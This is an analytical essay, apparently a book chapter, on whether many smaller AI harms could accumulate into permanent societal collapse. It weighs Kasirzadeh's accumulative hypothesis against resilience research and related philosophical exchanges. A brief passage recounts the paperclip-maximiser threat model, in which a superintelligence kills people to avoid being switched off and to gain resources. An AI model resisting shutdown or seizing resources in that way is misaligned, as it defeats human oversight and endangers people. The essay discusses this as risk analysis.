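# Could AI turn existing social strains into an existential catastrophe? The accumulation argument and the resilience reply

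## What counts as an existential catastrophe, and what makes a society resilient

An existential catastrophe ends the human species or permanently ruins its prospects. Researchers who study AI as a possible cause have mostly pictured one abrupt event, such as people losing control of a machine far more capable than they are. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that AI could also cause such a catastrophe slowly, through many smaller harms that weaken societies until a further shock makes them collapse. Critics reply that complex societies routinely absorb and repair damage. The dispute depends on how bad an outcome must be to count as existential and what enables a society to withstand harm.

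Suppose a new respiratory virus arrives in the same week in two countries with similar incomes, hospitals and age structures. In one, most people believe the health ministry and expect their neighbours to follow its advice. In the other, most people think the ministry lies and their neighbours break the rules. Both ministries ask the public to stay at home, and later to take a vaccine. People in the first country mostly cooperate, while many in the second object, so the death tolls probably differ.

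The COVID-19 pandemic was a rough test of this. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared infection rates in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, adjusting for conditions largely outside a government's control, such as altitude, season, population density and income. The established indices of pandemic preparedness had no meaningful link with infections, but infections were lower where people trusted the government, and lower still where they trusted one another. If these links were causal, the model implies that raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by about 40%.

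Most of the variation in infections between countries remained unexplained. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, found a similar link between trust and deaths in a group of mainly advanced countries, but some cases don't fit. *From disease- to people-centred pandemic management* reports no apparent excess mortality in Togo, a poor country whose state scored low on legitimacy. *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that German states with higher trust in institutions had fewer excess deaths in the first year but larger increases in the years after. Sixteen states make a small sample, and trust may have delayed some deaths without preventing them. The link between trust and survival is plausible and moderately well supported, but nobody has shown that it is causal.

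### Extinction, catastrophe and collapse

Most writers start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). A risk is existential if it threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to permanently and drastically destroy that life's potential for desirable development. Bostrom grades disasters by severity, from barely noticeable through endurable to crushing, and by scope, from a single person to almost all future generations. Existential disasters are crushing and, for practical purposes, permanent. Extinction is the obvious example, but the accumulation argument concerns what Bostrom calls an unrecovered collapse, in which people survive but lose much of their economic and technological capability and never get it back. A technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford research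 group that Bostrom led, suggests that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase because everyone understands it. That phrase would be misleading here because people survive the collapse.

Toby Ord, another philosopher at Oxford, defines existential catastrophe in nearly the same way, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. But in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he requires it to be "a single decisive event" and excludes a series of events that is bad only in total. Read strictly, this rules out a slow catastrophe by definition, which seems too quick a way to settle the question. On a milder reading, a decline that takes decades can still count if it passes a point after which recovery is no longer possible, because that point is decisive even if nobody notices it at the time. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the choices involved in defining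 the term, including whether to define it by how things actually turn out or by the prospects people had beforehand. This choice matters more for a slow decline than for an asteroid strike, because the date of an asteroid strike would be clear.

A global catastrophe is less severe than an existential one. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, define it as a catastrophic loss of life and well-being on a worldwide scale, and suggest the death of at least a tenth of humanity as a rough threshold. A tenth is about 800 million people today. Losing that many would be an immense disaster, but it would leave about as many people alive as there were in 2015, and it would not be existential if the survivors kept or rebuilt their institutions.

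Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher Bostrom quotes at length, made the point by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the survivors of a 99% war could still have a future. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and a life lasts about a century, around 10<sup>16</sup> lives are still to come. Cutting the risk of losing them all by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth, in expectation, a hundred million lives. This calculation assumes that a future life counts as much as a present one and that the value of lives simply adds up, and many philosophers reject one or both assumptions. Their objections affect how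 much priority existential risk deserves, but a disaster whose survivors could still have a future remains different from one that leaves nobody with a future.

Societal collapse falls between these categories and causes most of the confusion. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe global collapse as a rapid shift to a state in which the worldwide system of production and exchange can no longer meet most people's basic material needs. A global collapse is therefore a global catastrophe, but whether it is also existential depends on what happens next. Bostrom writes that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent needs to explain why recovery would fail. Many arguments about AI and social decay give reasons to expect only serious harm, which is enough to justify action but falls far short of an existential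 catastrophe.

### The shock and what it strikes

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard and vulnerability. Arnscheidt and colleagues define a hazard as the event or process that directly leads to the harm. Vulnerability is the property of a system that determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard produces. In the example of the two countries, the virus is the hazard, and distrust is part of the second country's vulnerability. Early research on global catastrophes often considered only the hazard, equating the risk from asteroids with the chance of an impact. But an impact that darkens the sky for a year would do far more harm to a world without food reserves than to one with them.

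A stressor is a slow pressure that weakens a society, such as distrust or long unemployment. A trigger is a sudden event that sets off a crisis in a society already under stress. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling 1973) describes an ecological example, the lake trout of Lake Michigan. The annual catch hovered around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940 and rose for the next four years. Then the population crashed, and by the 1950s it was close to extinction. The cause appeared to be the sea lamprey, a parasite that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built, but there were very few lampreys in the lake at the time of the crash. Decades of fishing had probably pushed the harvest to the most the stock could sustain, and heavy fishing also tends to leave a population with a younger mix of ages, so a small extra loss was enough. Holling concludes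 that without the lamprey, something else would have caused the crash, such as a run of bad weather, a new competitor or a change in the water.

The fishery showed no obvious sign of trouble for a long time, and its catch peaked just before the collapse. In other Great Lakes fisheries that crashed in the same way, such as the Lake Erie herring fishery, fish numbers did not recover when fishing eased. Kasirzadeh hypothesizes a similar pattern, in which AI harms gradually weaken a society as fishing weakened the fish stock, until a trigger that may have nothing to do with AI causes a collapse.

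### A ball in a valley

Holling used such cases to distinguish stability from resilience, which people often confuse. Stability is a system's ability to return quickly to its usual state after a disturbance, while resilience is its ability to absorb the disturbance and persist. A system can be resilient without being very stable. The spruce budworm, an insect of the Canadian forests, is rare for decades, then multiplies and destroys whole stands of mature fir, then becomes rare again. The forest is not very stable, but the outbreaks clear room for young trees and keep fir, spruce and birch growing side by side, so the forest persists. Thirty years of records on Canadian forest insects similarly showed that populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely but could withstand extremes, while those in mild climates stayed steady but coped badly with them.

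The usual picture of resilience is a ball in a valley. The ball is the present state of the system, and the valley is the range of states from which the ball rolls back to the bottom. Another valley, possibly a worse one, lies over the ridge. A shock pushes the ball uphill. If the ball doesn't cross the ridge, it rolls back and the system recovers. If it does, it rolls down the far side without any further push, and returning it takes a much larger push than the original shock.

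Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004) gave the picture its modern form in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*. They define resilience as a system's capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganise while keeping essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. They measure it by three features of the valley. Latitude is the valley's width, or how far the system can change before it can no longer recover. Resistance is the steepness of the valley's sides, or how hard it is to move the ball. Precariousness is how close the ball is to the ridge.

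The most useful point in their account is that a system can change valleys in two ways. The ball can cross the ridge, or the ridge can move past the ball. Many lakes, for example, have a clear state and a murky one, full of algae. When fertiliser from nearby farms builds up in the soil and washes into the water, the valley of the clear state shrinks year by year, though the lake may look much the same. The fertiliser is a stressor, which reshapes the valley, while a trigger pushes the ball. Similarly, a society could lose most of its resilience without any sign of it in the news. It could also be loud, quarrelsome and unstable and still be very hard to bring down. Visible turmoil is therefore weak evidence for either side of the debate about AI.

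This picture comes from ecology and has limits when applied to societies. People can sometimes see a threshold coming and move it, which is why Walker and colleagues treat adaptability, the capacity of people to manage resilience, as a separate property of human systems. Holling warned that measuring resilience takes immense knowledge of the system. Acquiring that knowledge is difficult for a lake, and nobody has come near it for a country, let alone the world, so claims that a society is "close to the edge" are judgements, not measurements. He also admitted that his sample of cases was biased, since some badly disturbed systems recover fully. Most of the recoveries he knew of were in open systems, where new arrivals from elsewhere restocked the damaged area. A ruined country can likewise draw on its neighbours, but after a worldwide collapse, recovery could draw only on the regions that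 had survived.

### What holds a system up and what brings it down

Resilience differs from robustness, which is the ability to carry on unchanged under strain. A brick house that withstands a gale is robust, while a family that loses its house, moves in with relatives and finds new work is resilient. Redundancy means having spare parts or parallel routes that keep a system working when one part fails, as when a household with electric heating also keeps a wood stove. A second electric heater would be useless in a power cut, so backups also need diversity. Arnscheidt and colleagues worry that the world is losing diversity, as a few staple grains, companies and countries now dominate food production.

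Fragility is the tendency to suffer large failures from small shocks. A traveller who leaves two minutes to change trains has a fragile plan, since a three-minute delay can make them an hour late. People keep making such plans because they are the fastest when nothing goes wrong.

Feedback occurs when a system's state affects that same state in turn. Self-correcting feedback damps a change. A thermostat does this with room temperature, and the human body has strong defences against changes in its own temperature, since a shift of a few degrees can be fatal. Self-reinforcing feedback enlarges a change, as in a bank run, where each withdrawal gives other depositors a reason to withdraw. Systems theorists call the two kinds negative and positive, which misleads newcomers because negative feedback is often beneficial. It can also be harmful. Arnscheidt and colleagues give the example of the fossil-fuel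 industry, where subsidies and decades of disinformation have helped to keep a harmful arrangement in place. A society's ability to correct itself therefore depends on which changes its feedbacks damp.

In a cascade, a failure in one part of a system causes failures in others. If an aircraft's morning flight leaves late, its next three flights are delayed, and passengers miss connections on other airlines. In March 2021 a container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Connections also protect a system, because they let help reach the part in trouble. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment to show both effects. If a hundred ladders leaning against a wall are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Mathematical work on networks gives conditions under which one effect outweighs the other.

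A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change produces a large, abrupt and self-sustaining one that is hard to undo. In the ball picture, it is the top of the ridge. Holling drew an example from a seventeen-year experiment in cattle country in the western United States. Once shrubs and trees grow dense enough to take most of the soil moisture, removing all the cattle does not bring the grass back. Whether societies have thresholds this sharp is disputed, and people who discuss social tipping points often assume they exist without showing it.

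The AI abilities that matter most to the chapters ahead are fairly ordinary by the standards of late 2026. Widely available systems write fluent text and working software, imitate faces and voices, and do many kinds of office work with limited supervision. Firms and public agencies use other, often simpler, systems to rank what people read, screen job applicants and score borrowers. Kasirzadeh lists the social harms that researchers associate with such tools, including manipulation, false content at scale, automated cyberattacks, discrimination, surveillance and the displacement of workers. None of these harms requires a machine that can outwit humanity. In the vocabulary above, most of them are stressors, although a large cyberattack could also be a trigger. Heavy reliance on AI also creates a vulnerability, because people who hand over a task tend to lose the means of doing it themselves.

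## The argument that many smaller AI harms could add up to permanent collapse

Researchers usually treat social harms like these separately from the danger that AI will end civilisation. In 2023 the machine learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of biased AI systems, and that hers were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh cites the interview as an example of this division, which she thinks is mistaken. She argues that the harms Gebru studies could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe.

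Her paper, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms people, would cause an existential catastrophe in one abrupt event. The standard illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain material it could turn into paperclips. The example assumes that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a brilliant machine could pursue an absurd one. It also assumes that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.

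According to the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total does great damage. The comparison illustrates the idea but makes it look better supported than it is. Climate scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air and estimate how much warming a given amount will cause, but nobody has a similar measure of accumulated social damage or a law that links it to collapse.

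### One machine or many

Kasirzadeh separates the hypotheses by where the disturbance starts, how it spreads and how the catastrophe unfolds.

| | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Source of disturbance | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Pattern of spread | Quickly into almost every part of society | Through particular clusters of institutions, whose troubles then interact |
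| Course of the catastrophe | Runs in one direction and speeds up, with nothing to check it | Builds up gradually, with partial recoveries, until a trigger |

In nature, something usually checks runaway growth, as when predators run short of prey. A superintelligence would face no such check, because each computer it took over would make it better at taking over the next. In the accumulative case, these checks exist at first but gradually fail. Kasirzadeh draws the path as a zigzag, where societies partly recover from some disruptions but grow more fragile overall.

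In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a related risk that does not depend on collapse. They worry that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over the work that made people necessary. Such a society could keep running efficiently without serving the people in it. The paper places Kasirzadeh's hypothesis alongside a scenario Bostrom described in 2002, a slow "whimper" in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values.

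Later papers have also used Kasirzadeh's language with other meanings. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual loss of control" almost word for word as she defines her accumulative hypothesis, but illustrates it with people who lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative AI risk" to mean risk that builds up through repeated exchanges between users and AI systems. Kasirzadeh's own claim is about whole societies, and it requires both a long weakening and a shock that makes them collapse permanently.

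### From a fault to a collapse

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another, to explain how harm could spread in four stages. The first is a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model or corrupted data that several models learned from. The second is propagation, in which the effect travels along connections, as when one mistaken trade sets off automatic trades elsewhere in a market. The effect may then cascade, growing as one system's error becomes another's input or as a disturbance travels in a loop and comes back stronger each time. The last stage is transition, the crossing of a tipping point, which Kasirzadeh compares to a glass that holds under rising pressure and then shatters.

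Power grids have gone through such episodes, including the large blackouts of 2003 in North America and Europe that she cites, and power was restored. A grid can suffer many cascades and recover fully from each. For harms to accumulate, each episode has to leave society a little weaker than before, perhaps by using up trust or by driving out people who know how to do a job without the machine. The four stages explain how damage spreads and grows, but not why it would last.

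The best candidates come from her account of three subsystems of global society. In the economic subsystem, AI takes over routine mental work, which hits middle-skilled service workers hardest. The gains go mainly to people who already have the means to adapt, so inequality grows. In the political subsystem, targeted misinformation gradually shifts public opinion. Surveillance can also escalate, as citizens resist it and the government responds by watching them more closely, until democratic institutions weaken. In the military subsystem, armed forces and intelligence agencies build AI into their operations, which influences the technologies that states develop and the balance of power between them.

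Changes in any of the three can compound through the others, since governments fund and regulate the technology that is changing the economy, and military needs influence both. The surveillance loop is the clearest part of the account because Kasirzadeh identifies who acts and why. She only sketches the military part, where she expects feedback between military AI and rivalry among states but doesn't explain how it would leave a society less able to recover.

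### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh combines these parts in a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI assistants help people make decisions and keep them company, AI agents run much of the home and of industry, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data.

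Fakes and false stories have polluted public information so badly that rational debate is nearly impossible. AI systems tailor propaganda to each person, and each success makes that person easier to manipulate next time. Criminals steal identities and break into household devices, which they link into networks to attack power grids and communications. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell whether a document is genuine or whether a message really comes from someone they trust.

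Democracies as well as authoritarian states practise mass surveillance, and people censor themselves because somebody might be watching. Surveillance systems also single out some groups for unjustified scrutiny, which deepens existing inequalities.

In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few new ones have replaced them, because AI systems handle their own maintenance, optimisation and creative development. Governments have failed to provide an adequate universal basic income, partly because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. The richest 0.1% of people, roughly nine million, control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs with separate technologies and financial systems. AI trading has made markets prone to sudden failures.

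Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Economies crash, and the unstable financial markets collapse. Protests and riots follow, and social divisions deepened by years of disinformation hamper efforts to restore order. AI systems that made minor errors in calm conditions now make serious ones, and the failures reach hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, possibly fought with AI weapons and without legal constraints.

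The order of events is plausible, but Kasirzadeh chose the 40% and 70% figures rather than deriving them from a forecast, and the economists she cites on jobs and inequality disagree with one another. Some elements of the scenario, such as the engineered pathogens, also play no role in the collapse.

The size of the trigger is a bigger problem. In her introduction Kasirzadeh writes that "a modest perturbation" could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, and that claim is much of what makes her hypothesis interesting. The trigger in her scenario is an attack on the grids of three continents, which is not modest. A long blackout on that scale would kill many people even where jobs were plentiful and trust was high. She presents the attack as the culmination of years of smaller ones, so accumulated harm partly explains the trigger as well as the weakness it exploits. But the scenario covers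 only an attack on the world of 2040. To see how much the accumulated harm matters, one would need to compare that attack with the same attack on a healthier world.

### The argument in five steps

Kasirzadeh does not set out her argument as a list of premises. Put in that form, it has five steps:

1. AI worsens strains that societies already have.
2. The strains feed one another.
3. Societies lose the capacity to correct them.
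4. A trigger brings worldwide collapse.
5. The collapse is permanent.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each of the five steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about 17%. Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities, and these figures are only illustrative. Each step can also hold to a greater or lesser degree. The chance of collapse, for example, depends heavily on how much AI worsens existing strains. The first four steps would be enough for a global catastrophe, and Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her view, which she calls accumulative catastrophic risk. This version doesn't require the collapse to be permanent.

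She argues most fully for the claim that AI worsens existing strains, citing research on biased algorithms, manipulation, privacy and automation. Some of her evidence fits the claim only loosely. To show that democracies have adopted the surveillance methods of authoritarian states, she cites the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and Poland's use of the Pegasus spyware against civil society groups. Spyware can break into a phone without any AI, so these cases are better evidence of governments' willingness to spy than of what AI adds. Her evidence of self-censorship includes a qualitative study from Uganda and Zimbabwe, which can show how surveillance changes people's behaviour but not how common the change is.

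She supports the claim that strains feed one another with mechanisms such as the surveillance loop and examples of cascades in grids and markets. These make the claim credible but don't show how strong the links are, and the outcome depends on that strength. If each round of a loop passes on half of the disturbance it received, the total effect can never exceed twice the original disturbance. If each round passes on slightly more than it received, the effect keeps growing until something stops it. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) extends her hypothesis to employment, with falling shared prosperity and impaired learning leading to polarisation and then catastrophe. Its historical parallel is the industrial revolution, which is an awkward choice because industrial societies went through great upheaval and survived.

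Kasirzadeh mostly asserts that societies would lose their capacity to correct the damage, although her scenario contains the material for a good argument. Societies find and fix their mistakes through journalism, elections, courts and protest. Several of the harms in her scenario damage these means of correction. Fakes make it harder to find out what has gone wrong, self-censorship stops people from talking about it, and profiling puts pressure on those who do. Unlike a flood, disinformation damages a country's ability to learn about the problem itself. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario is self-reinforcing.

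The last two steps depend almost entirely on the scenario. Systems research supports the general idea that a weakened system can tip into another state, but Kasirzadeh stipulates that a worldwide collapse follows the blackout. When the scenario ends, recovery is "extremely challenging" and "the potential for irreversible collapse is a stark reality", but her hypothesis requires the collapse to actually be irreversible.

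### Two objections and her replies

Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or ruining its prospects. She replies that no past civilisation existed in a world as connected as today's. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life everywhere, and a modern collapse could spread the same way.

The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread far and fast, but it isn't evidence that a collapse would be permanent. World output fell in 2020 and passed its earlier level in 2021, and the connections that carried the virus also carried vaccines. The reply therefore makes a worldwide collapse more plausible, but the objection was about whether a collapse would last.

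Kasirzadeh could have given the stronger reply that a worldwide collapse would leave no intact neighbours to help with recovery. Besides spreading the damage, connections between regions would then make recovery harder, unless some regions suffered less and could help the others recover.

She also considers the objection that her hypothesis is useless for assessing risk because nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. She answers that the complexity is an advantage, because a more realistic picture would help people decide what to monitor. In her view, the paperclip story is elegant but overlooks how AI interacts with a complicated world.

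This is a fair defence of the hypothesis as a guide to research, but it does not make the hypothesis testable. Kasirzadeh's zigzag has no time scale, so it is consistent with a year in which trust recovers and unemployment falls, and also with a bad year. Her supporters need to say what would count against it. One possibility is evidence that societies recover from each AI-related shock as quickly as from the last. If harm were wearing down their resilience, recovery should usually become slower or less complete.

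### Thresholds without a location

Kasirzadeh is open about many of the gaps in her argument. Her hypothesis depends on thresholds beyond which social harms become critical, but she doesn't say where they lie. In a note she writes that setting them would take risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and regular updating, and she leaves the task to others. She also calls for dynamic models, which calculate how quantities such as trust and unemployment would affect one another over time, and for testing them against historical data. Her paper contains diagrams and a story, but no equations. She says it is uncertain how different feedback loops interact, and asks what early warnings might show that self-correcting feedback is about to fail.

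*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) offers one possible model of a strand of the problem, in which help from AI can wear down people's capacity to adapt to new situations. In the model, people maintain that capacity by exploring problems themselves, and AI help replaces some of the exploring, so more help always lowers its growth rate. Current performance gives little warning, because people who rely on AI may do well at familiar tasks while becoming less able to cope with change.

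The long-run outcome depends on how heavily people use AI. Below a critical level of use, the model has two stable states, one with high capacity and one with none, separated by a threshold. A group that starts above the threshold settles at the high state, while a group that falls below it slides towards zero. Above the critical level, the high state disappears. Falling below the threshold and losing the high state correspond to the two ways the ball can leave a valley in the ball picture.

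The threshold follows from the model's equations, but only because they include increasing returns, meaning that people with more capacity are better at building it. Whether real skills work this way is an empirical question, and trust between citizens may behave quite differently. Even a well-tested model of skills would cover only one part of the third step, the loss of the capacity to correct harm. A model of the whole hypothesis would also have to connect skills, jobs, trust and conflict, and estimate how strongly each affects the others.

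### Would a halt in AI progress remove the danger?

An exchange among philosophers showed that the distinction between the hypotheses has practical consequences. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then describes four ways humanity could survive, any one of which would be enough. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough (a "technical plateau"). Humanity could ban the research (a "cultural plateau"). Powerful systems could have goals that lead them to spare people, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

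Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, replies that a technical plateau would not remove accumulative risk, which she also calls aggregative risk. That risk comes from institutions using AI widely, in connected ways and without suitable safeguards. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, banks, courts, hospitals and armies could keep adopting existing systems.

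Her model case is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. For a long time this seemed harmless, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, which hid how weak the banks had become. Small failures never became large enough to provoke stricter rules, so reserves kept falling until the system could no longer absorb a shock.

This is a problem for the hope that an accident will frighten the world into banning powerful AI, a route Cappelen and his co-authors consider more promising than careful reflection. If resilience erodes unnoticed, the first accident bad enough to change public opinion may come after society has lost the ability to withstand it. Vredenburgh's example fits the second, third and fourth steps of the argument well, at least within one sector, but it does not fit the fifth. Banking systems have recovered from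 crises, and Vredenburgh notes that central banks now run stress tests, which simulate shocks to find out whether banks could survive them.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that their model already covers slow catastrophes because it looks thousands of years ahead. If fairly weak AI systems drove humanity to extinction over several centuries, they would have been powerful enough to destroy humanity, so by definition no technical plateau would have occurred. This answer is consistent, but it makes a technical plateau harder to reach, because AI would have to stall at a level that is harmless however widely and however long people use it. Anyone who finds the accumulative hypothesis plausible should therefore expect less protection from a halt in progress.

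Their definition of survival also allows some of what Kasirzadeh fears. They say humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, suffers a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or loses its autonomy to dominant AI systems. A permanent collapse that left half of humanity alive, poor and free of AI control might therefore count as survival.

Vredenburgh finds a further problem in the precautionary principle, which roughly tells decision-makers to avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. A hospital that adopts one more AI tool adds almost nothing to the risk of collapse and may help many patients, so the principle permits it. The same is true of the next hospital, and of every ministry and bank. The combined risk from these decisions could be one that the principle forbids, but the principle does not specify whether to judge them individually or together.

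Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a description of politics. They argue that in an ideal application of the principle, each year's decision should account for the fact that AI becomes harder to remove as society comes to depend on it, and at some point the rising risk would require a ban. They concede that in practice it may be difficult to tell when that point has come. Without a measure of how much resilience has been lost, a government could follow the principle sincerely and still act too late, or ban useful systems that were doing no lasting damage.

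## The weaker claim that AI makes other catastrophes more likely

Someone who doubts that AI could wear societies down until they collapse for good can still accept that AI's social harms make it more likely that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, will end civilisation. On this view, the harms are existential risk factors rather than existential risks, a distinction that Ord drew in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

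### What a risk factor is

A risk factor raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond to one, even if it poses no existential threat itself. The standard example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive such a war, but it could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord explained that a risk factor can be measured by how much total existential risk would fall without it. He guessed that guaranteeing no great-power war this century would lower the total by about a tenth. Since he puts the total at one in six, the threat of great-power war accounts for roughly one in sixty. He puts the risk from asteroids far below 1%, so by his figures preventing war matters more, even though an asteroid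 could kill everyone directly.

These are guesses, and other estimates differ widely. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a range of 0.05% to 2% for the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century. Factors also overlap, so their sizes need not add up to the total. If war and distrust both raise the risk from pandemics, removing one also reduces how much risk the other adds.

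How much a risk factor adds to the total risk depends heavily on which risks it raises. Ord puts the chance that a natural pandemic causes extinction at about one in 10,000 per century. He imagines a one-in-twenty chance of climate change extreme enough to make that outcome ten times as likely. On those figures, climate change would add less than one in 20,000 to the total risk. He puts the risk from AI systems with goals hostile to human interests at one in ten, so a strain on governments that raised that risk by a tenth would add one in a hundred, over 200 times as much.

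### Paths from today's AI to other disasters

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, applied the idea to AI systems that already existed or were close to release. In most of the paths they described, AI raises the risk by changing the balance of power or the flow of information.

Of the ways AI could make other catastrophes more likely, rivalry between states affects the widest range of risks. Governments that fear falling behind in AI may skimp on safety, invest in autonomous weapons and cooperate less. These choices make war more likely, and with it the use of nuclear or biological weapons. A race also takes money and attention away from reducing other dangers.

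The information path starts with the systems that choose what people see online. Companies tune these systems to hold attention, which favours content that provokes anger. Voters become more polarised and their representatives refuse to compromise, which stalls laws that would deal with large dangers. False beliefs also do direct damage when an outcome depends on what millions of people do, as with vaccination in a pandemic.

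Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that surveillance could help a repressive regime become permanent, which would itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. This could happen without any other hazard, so it goes beyond the claim that AI is only a risk factor.

They make a rough ranking by counting how many of their six sources of risk each factor affects. Rivalry between states affects five and surveillance only one, so they suggest giving rivalry priority in research. They are right to call such deductions "speculative at best", because the count leaves out how large each risk is and how much AI raises it. As Ord's pandemic figures show, a small increase in one large risk can outweigh a large increase in several small ones.

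The paper also sets aside most of AI's benefits. This is reasonable in a work about dangers, but it means the paper cannot show whether AI raises existential risk overall. A tool that helps someone design a pathogen may also help others design a vaccine, and AI assists both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. The paper makes a good case that the paths exist, but it does not estimate how much risk they add.

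### Weaknesses as well as hazards

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas approach the problem from law and policy in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). They think researchers have paid too much attention to spectacular hazards and too little to slow, undramatic routes to existential catastrophe. They express existential risk as hazard times vulnerability times exposure, where exposure is the point at which a hazard meets a weakness. An earthquake threatens a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone and its buildings can collapse. The chapter puts no numbers on the three quantities, so the formula mainly shows that reducing any one of them reduces the risk.

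They sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them.

| Type | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Being human | People need a steady supply of food, water and air |
| Passive | Failure to act | Governments do not coordinate on existential risks |
| Active | Careless action | Farmers worldwide rely on a few staple crops |
| Intentional | A deliberate choice | Intelligence agencies leave software flaws open so that they can exploit them |

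AI's social harms would mostly be active vulnerabilities. Liu, Lauta and Maas mention unemployment from automation, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda. They worry that these trends could make people distrust regulators, lead to hasty laws and damage the international cooperation needed to deal with other dangers. They also show that one application can reduce some risks and increase others. AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian state find its opponents, or reveal the hidden nuclear weapons that deter an enemy from striking first.

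They then go further than the risk-factor claim, arguing that in a sufficiently vulnerable world a minor event could start a cascade that ends in an existential catastrophe. They cite studies of past civilisations, some of which seem to have fallen quickly after a small shock. Those collapses were regional. To extend the point to the whole world, the argument relies, as Kasirzadeh's does, on how connected the world has become, so it needs much the same evidence as hers.

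According to Arnscheidt and colleagues, societies create hazards and weaknesses for themselves because firms and governments do what benefits them, and nothing ensures that the result benefits the world as a whole. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and 78 fossil-fuel producers account for more than 70% of all the carbon dioxide that people have emitted. Each has its own reasons to keep its weapons or keep producing. Vulnerability grows in a similar way, because each firm or ministry saves money by cutting its spare capacity, as the banks in Vredenburgh's example did with their reserves.

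Their framework also includes amplification, in which a hazard does far more damage than its direct impact, and latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. Their example of latent risk is cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, because the planet would warm very quickly if a war stopped the spraying. Losing skills through reliance on AI could be a similar risk, because much of the harm would appear only when an AI system failed.

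Arnscheidt and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh for the claim that AI could contribute to catastrophe through social and economic disruption, but they add no evidence of their own. They also admit that it is hard to describe slow, interacting causes as hazards that each have a probability. The same problem makes the weaker claim hard to quantify, although simple arithmetic still shows which numbers matter.

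### Three chances multiplied together

The risk of permanent collapse over a century can be written as a product:

risk = chance of a major hazard × chance that it becomes a global collapse × chance of no recovery

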